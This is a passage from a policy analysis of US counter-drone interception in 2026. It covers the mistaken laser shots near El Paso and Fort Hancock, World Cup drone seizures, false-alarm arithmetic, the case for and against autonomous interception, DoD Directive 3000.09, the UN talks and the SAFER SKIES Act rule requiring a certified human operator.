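About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles southeast of El Paso, after mistaking it for a threat. CBP had launched the drone without coordinating with the military task force at the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. The soldiers had authority to use the counter-drone system.

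The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA issued a joint statement about a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. They did not say whose drone it was or what weapon was used against it, but members of Congress said the military had used a laser. The FAA closed a smaller area this time, and commercial flights continued.

DefenseScoop dates the shot to Wednesday 25 February, but *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) dates it to the following day, when the FAA closed the airspace and lawmakers made the incident public. One of DefenseScoop's sources said that the military had coordinated its use of the system with the FAA. If so, that did not prevent the mistake, because soldiers can have FAA approval to use a weapon without knowing who owns the drone in front of them.

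### People, software or coordination

The two shots seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. At Fort Hancock the object really was a drone, but the soldiers did not know it belonged to their own government. The Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* reports a Pentagon official's initial assessment that CBP had not told the military it was flying there. A shared list of flights or a phone call would probably have prevented the shot.

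The crew near El Paso apparently mistook a balloon for a drone. Better coordination with the FAA might have delayed the shot and avoided the sudden airspace closure, but the FAA wouldn't necessarily have recognised the balloon. Published accounts leave out what the sensors showed, whether software labelled the object as a drone and how long the crew watched it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the mistake was human.

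Officials have disagreed about how well the agencies coordinated. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that leaders of the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA had acknowledged, at a classified briefing on 4 March, serious failures between agencies. Duffy had earlier said he did not think communication was the problem at El Paso. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, called the operation a joint mission and said officials were "continuing to work on the communication", according to the Associated Press' *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026).

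Officials also gave conflicting accounts of the coordination before the El Paso incident, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026). A Pentagon nominee told senators that it had lasted 14 months and that the law did not require the FAA's approval, but the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated". Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate.

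People operated the weapons in both incidents, so neither shows how well autonomous interception works. At Fort Hancock, a program with the same sensor data and no record of CBP's flight might have made the same mistake faster. A complete list of government flights might have prevented the mistake, whether a program or a soldier controlled the weapon.

The government tested software that can stop an operator from firing. In March, evaluators at a New Mexico missile range flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would shut off when it detected the aircraft's signals. The laser also shut off unexpectedly because of an unrelated aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles away, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). The FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement in April. This safeguard protects aircraft that transmit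 a recognisable signal, but it would not identify a balloon.

The military has since used a laser at the border more often. In September 2026, officials told CBS News that the laser had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). This suggests that the laser works against drones, but it does not establish that the crew identified each one correctly.

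### Who flew at the World Cup

The World Cup provides better evidence of who flies drones near large events. By 15 July 2026, the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the US venues, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026). The next day, the FBI announced that federal agencies had seized more than 700 since the tournament began on 11 June. Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026) adds that the seizures took place across all 11 US host cities and that there had been several arrests.

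Few of the pilots seem to have been malicious. Early in the tournament, law enforcement sources told the Miami Herald that the pilots they had cited were hobbyists with no apparent wish to cause harm. By early July, after more than 500 seizures, CSIS wrote that very few of the cases involved malicious actors. In Kansas City, Airspace Link's co-founder, Ana Healander, described unauthorised, high-risk flights as "a small slice of the total". Her company sells software for managing drone traffic, so it has an interest in telling harmless flights apart, but her description agrees with the other two accounts.

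None of these sources gives an exact number of malicious pilots. An arrest would not prove that a pilot was malicious, because police can also arrest a careless pilot for breaking the flight ban.

Seizing a drone is also different from intercepting it in flight. An officer can find the pilot, order them to land the drone and then confiscate it. The Miami Herald reports that teams on the ground most commonly confronted pilots, and an FBI agent in Boston spoke of "seizing them from operators". However, in the Department of Transportation's announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones". Readers could easily take this to mean that counter-drone systems forced them all out of the air, which the other accounts do not support.

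Earlier figures partly separate the two outcomes. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reported at the start of July that the authorities had detected 1,139 drones, mitigated more than 300 "without the use of force" and seized more than 500. The last two groups may overlap, because officers can take over a drone by radio, land it and then seize it.

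Officials did not explain how they had mitigated the 300 drones. If officers used radio takeover or another electronic method every time, they did so against at least 26 per cent of the drones they detected, a much higher share than at earlier events. Autonomy Global reports about 175 technical mitigations for more than 1,400 illegal drones in recent years, or roughly 12 per cent, and figures in the FBI's 2024 testimony work out at 8 per cent. Crews may have used their equipment more readily at the World Cup, or the 300 may include drones that landed after officers spoke to the pilot.

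Officers seized fewer than half of the drones detected. Some of the other 900 or so may have flown away before officers arrived, and some may have been drones already counted, on a second flight. The pilots officers missed may also have differed from those they caught, because a hobbyist who stays beside the take-off point is easier to find than someone studying the stadium's security, who has a reason to leave quickly.

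Even with that gap, the tournament is strong evidence that hostile drones were rare. Patel said it passed without a major security incident. If even one in twenty of the detected drones had been on its way to attack, there would have been about 80 attempts, and the authorities are unlikely to have stopped all of them without announcing any.

### Why most alarms would be false

When hostile drones are rare, even accurate software will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose that 2 of 1,600 detected drones are hostile. The World Cup figures do not include a count of hostile drones, so this number is only an illustration. Suppose also that the software flags 99 per cent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones:

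> hostile drones flagged = 2 × 0.99 ≈ 2
>
> harmless drones flagged = 1,598 × 0.05 ≈ 80
>
> share of flagged drones that are hostile = 2 ÷ 82 ≈ 2.4 per cent

The software classifies 95 per cent of all the drones correctly, but 80 of the 82 it flags as hostile are harmless. The proportion of alarms that are false, here about 98 per cent, is called the false discovery rate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) uses this measure for cameras that detect drones, dividing false detections by all detections.

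Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this software when nearly every drone is harmless. A supplier could truthfully advertise the software as 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 1,598 of the 1,600 drones correctly, or 99.9 per cent, and would miss both attacks.

The result depends on how many harmless drones the software wrongly flags and how common hostile drones are. In each row below, the software still catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones:

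| Hostile drones among 1,600 | Harmless drones wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged drones that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 82 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 18 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.1% | about 4 | 55% |
| 20 | 5% | 99 | 20% |
| 800 | 5% | 832 | 95% |

With two hostile drones, most of the software's alarms would be false if it wrongly flagged more than about one harmless drone in 800. The last row is closer to a battlefield, where half the drones might belong to the enemy. There, 95 per cent of the drones the same software flagged would be hostile. Good results from a war zone therefore don't show that most of the drones a system flagged near a stadium would be hostile.

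The consequences of false alarms also depend on how people use the alarms. Spread over the tournament's 39 days, 82 alarms would be about two a day across the whole country. Officers could investigate that many if they had enough time to check each drone before deciding whether to stop it. Software that intercepted every drone it flagged would stop 80 harmless ones, and whether that was acceptable would depend partly on how much harm a missed attack could do.

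A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose officers look at the camera picture and speak to colleagues on the ground, and can then dismiss 95 per cent of the harmless drones the software flagged. Only four harmless drones would remain alongside the two hostile ones. But the extra evidence may arrive too late, because finding a pilot can take longer than the 90 seconds officials estimated for a decision at the World Cup.

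To show with 95 per cent confidence that software catches at least 99 per cent of hostile drones, testers would need about 300 hostile flights without a single miss. Real attacks are too rare to supply that many, since even two at every World Cup would take 150 tournaments. Developers can stage attacks instead, but the result then depends on how closely the people flying the test drones behave like real attackers.

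## Does speed justify letting the machine decide?

A short decision window does not by itself justify autonomous interception. Someone who wants software to decide has to defend four premises:

1. Some attacks leave less time than a person needs.
2. No other measure restores enough time.
3. Software would judge well enough in the time left.
4. Its errors would cost less than the attacks it stops.

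The argument needs all four, and they may hold at one site and fail at another.

### Attacks that leave too little time

The timing figures support the first premise. A drone detected at 2 km and flying at 40 m/s leaves about 10 seconds to decide, while volunteers in a radar task needed 9 to 15 seconds to judge one object. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande similarly argue that human operators in war won't be able to keep up with the data or the pace of decisions once armies use thousands of drones at a time.

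Officers who guard US events put it less strongly. James Peaco of the FBI said there was little time to judge each drone, but Brock Whorton of the Coast Guard found with experience that there was time to decide. Whorton's experience is a good guide to hobbyists' drones, but CSIS points out that the World Cup's defences existed for "the rare, deliberate drone", which may behave differently. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched small drones from hiding places inside Russia and hit bombers far from the front, so defenders can't assume that an attacker's drone will have to cross miles of watched airspace.

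Software can also be too slow, as the earlier timing example showed, which is a problem for the first premise. If the delays are the same and an officer takes 12 seconds to judge a drone flying at 40 m/s, instant software approval changes the outcome only when sensors first detect the drone between 1,580 and 2,060 metres away.

That band grows quickly when several drones arrive together. An officer who judges ten drones one by one needs 120 seconds, so the sensors would have to detect all of them 6,380 metres away. If the sensors detected them between 1,580 and 6,380 metres away, software could approve interceptions that the officer would reach too late, provided the site had enough interceptors. The first premise is therefore true, but it matters much more for a group of drones than for one.

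### Other ways to gain time

Agencies can gain time in several ways without giving software the decision. The figures below are for drones flying at 40 m/s, with the same delays as before:

| Measure | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range detection | 12 seconds to judge one drone if sensors detect it at 2,060 m | Ten drones judged one by one require 6,380 m |
| Flight restrictions | Fewer lawful flights to sort through | Careless pilots still enter, and a ban does not slow a drone |
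| Finding the pilot | Better evidence of intent, and often a safe landing | Usually takes a minute or more |
| Launching early | About 20 more seconds to decide | Needs an interceptor for every serious alarm |
| Advance authorisation | A human decision made before the event | Software still picks out each drone |

Longer-range detection is the most straightforward way to gain time, and it helps with any method of mitigation, but its benefit depends on the sensors working together. CSIS quotes a warning from the Department of Homeland Security that uncoordinated systems "can interfere with each other and leave critical gaps in coverage". A force that has bought equipment from several makers might gain more seconds by coordinating it than by automating approval.

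The size of a no-fly zone also affects how much warning a crew gets. CSIS reports that the World Cup zones reached three and a half miles from each stadium but only one mile from the fan festivals. If a crew waited until a fast drone crossed the boundary, it would have about 100 seconds to decide at the stadium and less than one second at the festival. Larger zones would give crews more time, but they would ground more lawful flights and require sensors that could detect drones at the edge.

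Finding the pilot can take about a minute, as it did at the Super Bowl. That is quick enough for a slow drone detected far away but not for the cases that worry supporters of autonomy.

Launching the interceptor while the officer is still deciding is the most useful of these measures against a single fast drone. The officer stays in the loop only if the interceptor turns away when no approval arrives. If it attacks unless the officer calls it off, the officer is only on the loop. Launching early does not help with a drone detected at 800 metres, because the interceptor still can't reach it in time.

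Advance authorisation solves the timing problem completely, but it is still a limited form of the autonomous interception it is meant to replace, because software applies the commander's rule to a drone that no person has judged. Supporters can reasonably say that the commander remains responsible and has had time to think. Those are reasons to accept autonomous interception within limits, but they do not show that advance authorisation avoids it.

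So a force with good sensors can usually find the missing seconds elsewhere when it faces a single drone. The second premise is more convincing for a group attack. Extra officers help, and one officer may be able to approve a response to a tight formation as a whole, but ten drones arriving separately from different directions could overwhelm both arrangements.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that better sensors and more staff take years to obtain. Bondar and Mande warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because rivals learn from using autonomous systems while the United States deliberates. But they propose that the military experiment in its own training and exercises. Their argument supports testing autonomous interception but doesn't justify police trying it first above a crowd.

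### Whether software would judge well enough

The best defence of the third premise is that the software should be compared with a hurried officer, because there is no time to be a careful one. An officer with ten seconds can't find the pilot, call another agency and study the camera picture. The officer has mostly the same information as the software and takes longer to use it. The face-matching experiment lends this defence some support, because the software did better alone than people did with its help.

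How far speed justifies letting the machine decide depends on what the software has to judge. If the airspace around a base is closed and the enemy is attacking, the software may only need to establish that an object is a drone, is inside the closed zone and does not belong to friendly forces. Developers can test each of these judgements on known aircraft. Near a stadium, the software would also have to distinguish an attacker from a hobbyist violating the same airspace restriction, and nobody has a large set of real attacks to test that on.

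In 2003, the Patriot missile system's automation worked well against Iraqi missiles, the threat it was built for, but it also labelled an allied aircraft as a missile. Stopping attackers and recognising everyone else should therefore be assessed separately, because a high success rate at the first is little evidence of how well a system does the second.

More capable AI could narrow the gap by checking a list of approved flights, searching police reports and comparing several camera views in the time an officer takes to read one line of a display. It still couldn't use information that nobody had shared, such as details of the US Customs and Border Protection flight that soldiers mistook for a threat near Fort Hancock.

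Bondar and Mande also want the military to evaluate AI systematically after each mission, so that it learns where the software fails before giving it more freedom. There is little evidence yet of where it fails. They write that no one has fielded full autonomy from start to finish on board a drone, but later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Even if Russia is doing so, those drones attack targets in a war, and their results would not show how often an interceptor would wrongly stop a hobbyist's drone.

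The third premise is therefore plausible where any unknown drone is almost certainly hostile, and unproven where most are not.

### Comparing the cost of errors and attacks

The fourth premise is about consequences, and a simple test shows what it requires. Letting software decide is worthwhile if:

> chance the drone is hostile × extra attacks stopped × cost of an attack
>
> is greater than
>
> chance the drone is harmless × wrongful interception rate × cost of a wrongful interception

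"Extra attacks stopped" means the share of attacks that software would stop and an officer would not. Suppose this share is 30 per cent, the software wrongly intercepts 5 per cent of harmless drones, and 1 drone in 1,000 is hostile. For each drone, letting the software decide then prevents, on average, 0.001 × 0.30, or 0.0003, times the harm of an attack. It causes 0.999 × 0.05, or about 0.05, times the harm of a wrongful interception. An attack must therefore do about 167 times as much harm as a wrongful interception to justify letting the software decide.

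| Share of drones that are hostile | How costly an attack must be |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 167 times an error |
| 1 in 100 | 16.5 times an error |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 times an error |
| 1 in 2 | one sixth of an error |

A serious attack could easily cost more than 167 times as much as a wrongful interception if the interception did little damage. If a wrongful interception cost only a hobbyist's $1,000 drone, an attack would need to cost just $167,000 to meet that ratio, and any attack that killed someone would exceed it. Software that gently landed drones by radio takeover might therefore pass the test even at a stadium.

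The result changes if an error can hurt people. Suppose a wrongful interception above a crowd has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. Counting only deaths, autonomy would be worthwhile only if an attack would kill at least 1.67 people on average. It would still be worthwhile against a drone carrying a powerful explosive, but perhaps not against one that would probably injure a few people.

These results also depend on the share of drones that are hostile, which nobody knows. If none of the roughly 1,600 drones detected at the World Cup was going to attack, the true share could be anything from zero to about 1 in 530. If it were 1 in 100,000, an attack would have to do about 16,700 times as much harm as an error. With the same risk to the crowd, it would have to kill 167 people.

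Supporters have a good reply, which is that software could decide only about drones that fly fast and straight at the crowd after a warning. Suppose such behaviour is 50 times as common among attackers as among other pilots. If 1 drone in 1,000 is hostile overall, about 1 in 21 of those that behave this way would be hostile, and the required ratio would drop from 167 to 3.3.

But this smaller group contains the harmless drones that look most like attackers, so the software would probably misjudge a larger share of them. If it wrongly intercepted half of them instead of 5 per cent, the ratio would rise to 33. The factor of 50 is also an assumption. At Levi's Stadium, the drone that headed quickly towards the stands belonged to someone who wanted a video of the match, and there are too few known attacks to establish how well such an approach predicts an attack.

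The figure of 30 per cent may also be too high. Software stops extra attacks only when it has enough time to act and an officer does not. If only 3 per cent of attacks met that condition, the ratio for a stadium with 1 hostile drone in 1,000 would be about 1,670. But officers also stop harmless drones by mistake, so a fair comparison counts only the errors that software would add. If officers wrongly stopped 1 per cent of harmless drones and software 5 per cent, the ratio at the 30 per cent figure would be 133 instead of 167. Software that stopped more attacks and fewer harmless drones than officers would be better whatever ratio was considered acceptable.

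Two drawbacks are easy to overlook. A fault in widely used software could cause the same mistake at many venues on the same day, which is less likely when different officers make separate judgements. The test also adds up gains and losses without considering who gains and who loses, so a pilot who loses a drone gets the same weight as a spectator whom the system protects, even if the pilot did nothing wrong.

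An agency can also bias the comparison by counting only one side. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in September 2026 to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone equipment as operational risks. In a revised memo of 5 November, he told them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

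These memos are about buying, approving and fielding equipment, where delays can last months, so they do not settle who should decide in the last ten seconds. Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, but if the Pentagon did not record wrongful interceptions as carefully, its figures would make faster action look better than it was.

### A base under attack and a full stadium

Under this test, a military base and a stadium may need different rules. During an attack on a base, perhaps half the unknown drones nearby are hostile, so autonomy can be worthwhile even if an attack does only a sixth as much harm as an error. The ground below may be empty, and the people on the base may have shelters. Over a stadium, hobbyists far outnumber attackers, and a falling drone could land on the spectators.

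Much of the military's experience comes from places unlike a city. CSIS quotes General C.Q. Brown, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that US forces gained it "where you don't have major population centers". The chain of command is also clearer on a base, where the commander has the authority to judge that an act is hostile and respond to it.

But even a base under attack could fail the test. If the software mistook a helicopter full of soldiers for a drone, that error could easily do more harm than six small drone attacks. A base would need a reliable way to recognise crewed aircraft before it let software fire at anything.

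An unknown drone over a military base in peacetime, like one over a stadium, may be very unlikely to be hostile, because hobbyists stray over US bases and other agencies fly there. It would make more sense to permit autonomous interception only during an attack than to permit it permanently because the site is military.

The same reasoning could apply to a stadium where two drones had exploded, since officers would have good reason to suspect a third. But ambulance helicopters and police drones would soon arrive, so the balance could change again within minutes, and somebody would have to notice and switch the system back.

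### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for weapons that choose their own targets. A weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

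Under these definitions, an officer who approves a response to one particular formation of drones is using a semi-autonomous system. A system authorised in advance to stop every drone in a zone is autonomous, however carefully the commander wrote the order, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific group.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. On both occasions these are two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The directive exempts several kinds of system from this senior review, including most of those that a base would use against drones:

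| Arrangement | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator selects each drone or one particular group | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software selects and attacks drones while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Software nets or rams drones and nobody supervises | Autonomous | Yes |
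| Software jams or takes over drones and nobody supervises | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |

A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defence can handle. The second row closely matches the argument from speed, since it covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to judge one by one. It also limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

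The exemption removes only the senior review. The system must still go through realistic testing, ordinary approval and a legal review, and the supervisor must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an automatic net fires half a second after its target comes within reach, a supervisor watching a screen cannot stop it in that half-second. A shorter decision window therefore makes it harder to qualify for the exemption.

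In the senior review, officials must check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything other than the target. This check would be particularly useful near crowds, but exempt systems skip it, although their tests must still aim to reduce unintended engagements, which include excessive harm to bystanders. The exemption for jamming and radio takeover is also based on the assumption that these methods are gentler. They often are, but a jammed drone can crash into the people underneath it.

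The directive applies the same rules on US soil as abroad, but the legal review must cover domestic as well as international law. It does not authorize anyone to shoot down a drone in the United States, so that authority has to come from elsewhere in the law. The wording of the exemption for installations clearly fits a staffed military base, but it would have to be stretched to cover a football stadium that soldiers were guarding for an evening.

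The directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or local police. If the Pentagon lent another agency an autonomous interceptor, as it lent a laser to US Customs and Border Protection near El Paso, the directive would govern how the Pentagon developed and fielded the weapon. It would not clearly govern that agency's decision to use the weapon.

The January 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force, with no sign of a published replacement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as the latest in March. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Bondar and Mande. That set a deadline in early September, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reports.

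People disagree about what the update should change. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned that a rapid revision could endanger US troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

Bondar and Mande want a broader definition that covers command software as well as the weapon. On a counter-drone site, that definition would clearly cover a program that chose which drone to stop and sent an interceptor after it, even if the interceptor only carried out commands. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions rather than rewriting them completely, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". For example, a Northern Command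 official described a system as having a human "on the loop", although it seemed to wait for an operator's order.

Congress may also act. The House Armed Services Committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" protection against small drones. Committee documents list another section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

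### Autonomous force against people and aircraft

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is about killing people. Critics argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it choose whom to kill violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on executions, extended this argument to policing in a 2016 article. Police may use force only when it is necessary in the particular situation, and Heyns argued that this requires a person's judgement. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* opposes autonomous weapons in both war and law enforcement, partly because it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons do.

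The argument from dignity has little force when the target is an uncrewed aircraft. Catching a drone in a net does not target a person, and the owner can buy another drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross made this distinction in 2021, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but only for limits on those that target objects.

The Red Cross has proposed strict limits on autonomous weapons, including using them only where no civilians are present and ensuring that people can supervise them and switch them off in time. A full stadium would fail the first condition, while an isolated base might meet it. The Red Cross wrote these limits for war, but the reason for the first applies equally to policing, because people underneath can be hurt even when nobody aimed at them.

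The arguments about necessity and responsibility also apply when the target is a drone rather than a person. Police who destroy a harmless drone have used force unnecessarily, even if nobody was injured, and someone should have to explain why. If software chose the target, the officer on duty may be unable to explain. A commander could answer for the rule the software followed, but that would not explain why this drone seemed dangerous.

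Finally, a system restricted to attacking objects could still endanger people if it mistook a crewed aircraft for a drone. Critics may also worry that a police force that accepts autonomous interceptors will later accept autonomous force against people. These uses are different enough for a legislature to permit the first and prohibit the second, but it would have to write that boundary into the law, since the same tracking software could serve both.

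### What the UN talks may cover

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, but did not succeed. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any new rules will be binding.

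Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the UN conference a "significant achievement". Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", as The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports. The chair, Julien Thöni, said the participating states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a text.

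An agreement from these talks would probably not cover ordinary police use. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on armed conflict. A 2001 amendment extended the treaty to civil wars but excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. It would therefore not normally apply to a single attack on a football match, or to a military base's response to a stray drone in peacetime. The talks' focus on "lethal" weapons is another obstacle, because police would choose nets and radio takeover to avoid killing anyone.

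The same amendment lets the states set a different scope for any later protocol, so they could write one that covers policing. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies to law enforcement as well as war, but such a treaty would need the consent of governments that have already resisted binding rules for their armies.

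## Who may stop a drone under the law

Until December 2025, a US police officer who stopped a drone in flight risked committing a federal crime. The SAFER SKIES Act removed most of that risk for trained officers. Under the federal rule that implements the Act, a person judges each drone and gives the command to stop it. The rule does not bind the FBI, other federal agencies or the armed forces.

### Why stopping a drone was a crime

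The laws that stood in the way deal with hijacking, sabotage, hacking and wiretapping. A drone counts as an aircraft, and the link to its pilot is a communication, so almost everything a counter-drone system does could break one of them. The Congressional Research Service lists the main ones, which match the methods roughly like this:

| What the officer does | Federal law it may break |
|---|---|
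| Reads the signals between a drone and its pilot | Wiretap Act, and the law on devices that record who is communicating with whom |
| Takes over the control link | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Jams satellite navigation | Ban on interfering with satellites |
| Nets, rams or shoots down the drone | Bans on destroying or seizing an aircraft |

Even detecting a drone with a radio receiver could be a crime if the receiver read the contents of the signal. Radar and cameras avoided that problem because they don't intercept communications. An officer could watch a drone on camera, look for the pilot and tell them to land, but could do little if the pilot refused or nobody found them.

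Congress made an exception in 2018 with the Preventing Emerging Threats Act, which allowed the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security to stop drones that posed a credible threat to "covered facilities or assets", which the two departments designated. The Department of Justice's *Advisory on the Application of Federal Laws* advised other agencies and companies that only the Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had such powers.

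Those powers were temporary. Donohue (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2025 that Congress had continued them "intermittently" and that they would expire that September. Federal teams preparing for the World Cup could not assume they would still have the power to stop a drone when the tournament began.

Local officers could take part only under federal authority. The FBI deputised them as members of its task forces, and they acted under federal supervision. CSIS reports that 60 state and local officers worked this way at the World Cup.

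### What changed in December 2025

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025. It lets state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies stop drones under their own authority once the federal government has trained and certified their officers.

A senior official in the police force decides whether a place qualifies for protection, and the federal government doesn't have to designate it as a covered facility. On this point, local police have more discretion than federal agencies had under the 2018 law.

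The Act also widened the federal powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two departments may now act when it is "necessary to enforce the law" or "protect the public", as well as to protect a covered facility. Local police may act only against a credible threat and have no general power to stop drones to enforce the law.

According to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026), the task-force arrangement shielded deputised officers only from federal law, whereas the new authority for certified local officers also overrides state and local laws. A state wiretapping law, for example, can't make a certified officer's properly conducted interception illegal.

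Local agencies' authority to stop drones ends on 31 December 2031 unless Congress extends it, so a city that buys equipment now may lose the right to use it before it wears out.

Congress gave the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security 180 days to write the regulations, a deadline that fell in mid-June 2026. They released an interim rule on 1 July, after the World Cup had begun, and it took effect immediately. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the departments skipped the usual advance public comment period, citing the deadline and urgent threats to public safety.

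### From the classroom to the command

The 2026 police rule first requires training. Officers who only detect drones and warn pilots take a free online course that lasts about an hour. Officers who will stop drones also attend a two-week course at the FBI's national training centre in Huntsville, Alabama. They must show that they can use each type of equipment the course covers, and their certificate applies only to those types. Prison officers can take a shorter course, but that certificate is valid only at prisons.

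A certified operator also needs the FAA's remote pilot certificate, the licence that commercial drone pilots hold. HSToday notes that the FBI's course doesn't teach drone flying. If a force buys an interceptor that a person has to fly, it will have to arrange the flying practice itself.

The rule makes the FBI centre the only body that can certify operators, although Unmanned Airspace's *US government gives wider responsibilities to local authorities for C-UAS training, certification* (2026) reported that certification need not come from a national school. The rule also bars private contractors from operating the equipment or judging threats. A manufacturer may maintain a system and teach officers to use it, but it can't sell a police force a service in which its own staff operate the system.

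Next, the agency writes a policy that names a senior official to approve operations, sets out tactical procedures and explains how officers will handle data. The agency's lawyer must agree to it. The agency then certifies through a federal website that the policy is in place, and recertifies every year. The FBI centre can audit the policy but does not approve it in advance.

The equipment must belong to a type on a federal list. A second list names products that have passed a review by several federal agencies. Until the second list includes products of a given type, police may use any product of that type, provided an operator has the right certificate and has completed the manufacturer's training. Early buyers may therefore be using equipment that federal reviewers have not assessed.

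At least 30 days before an operation, the agency sends a notice through the federal website to the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio. The notice gives the place, dates and equipment. The agency doesn't need approval from the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, and may go ahead if they don't reply. But it must finish coordinating with the FAA, and it needs the FCC's permission to switch on equipment that transmits radio waves. If the operation conflicts with a federal one, the Department of Justice can order changes or a delay.

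A week before the operation, the agency submits a plan signed by its approving official and certified by a lawyer. The plan covers the team, the equipment, approved flights in the area, and the risks to aircraft and the public. It can last up to 30 days, or a year at a prison or a venue that needs regular protection. The official who signs the plan cannot also stop drones during that operation.

When a drone appears, certified officers close to the situation must judge in real time whether it poses a credible threat. They must also make reasonable efforts to check that it isn't one they know has permission to fly. A designated person tracks approved flights and must be able to speak directly to the operator. This check could prevent mistakes like the one at Fort Hancock, but only if the agency flying the drone has told the team about the flight.

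The operator then gives the command and notifies the FAA within five minutes, or as soon as practicable. If an interception takes 20 seconds, a notice five minutes later is too late to warn a nearby helicopter, though it helps air traffic controllers deal with the aftermath. The safety of the interception depends on the earlier planning.

### What the planning settles

The rule gives agencies weeks to consider questions that a crew could not answer in seconds:

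| Question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does this place qualify for protection? | The agency's approving official | Before the operation |
| Could the equipment disrupt flights or radio? | The agency, the FAA and the FCC | During the 30-day notice period |
| Which methods suit the people and buildings below? | The agency, in its policy and plan | At least a week before |
| Is this drone on an approved flight? | The team, using what it knows | When the drone appears |
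| Does it pose a credible threat? | Certified officers | When the drone appears |
| Should the system stop it now? | The certified operator | When the drone appears |

If the plan for a football match specifies the permitted methods and lists the police and television drones, an operator with ten seconds left only has to judge the drone itself. That is still the hardest part, because the people who wrote the plan a week earlier couldn't know how a particular drone would behave.

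The signed plan is therefore not an advance authorisation. It permits the operation, and each interception still needs its own judgement.

In an emergency, when a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time to coordinate, the agency may stop it first and send the notices within two hours. The agency still needs certified operators and authorised equipment, and its crew must still judge that the drone is a credible threat.

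### One operator, and no orders to fire

Section 124.3(e) is one of two provisions of the rule that determine who controls an interception. It requires that a certified operator be the person who "directly executes the mitigation command or function". An uncertified person may not press the button, even with a certified officer supervising. Other staff may watch the screens, rank the threats and send patrols to look for the pilot.

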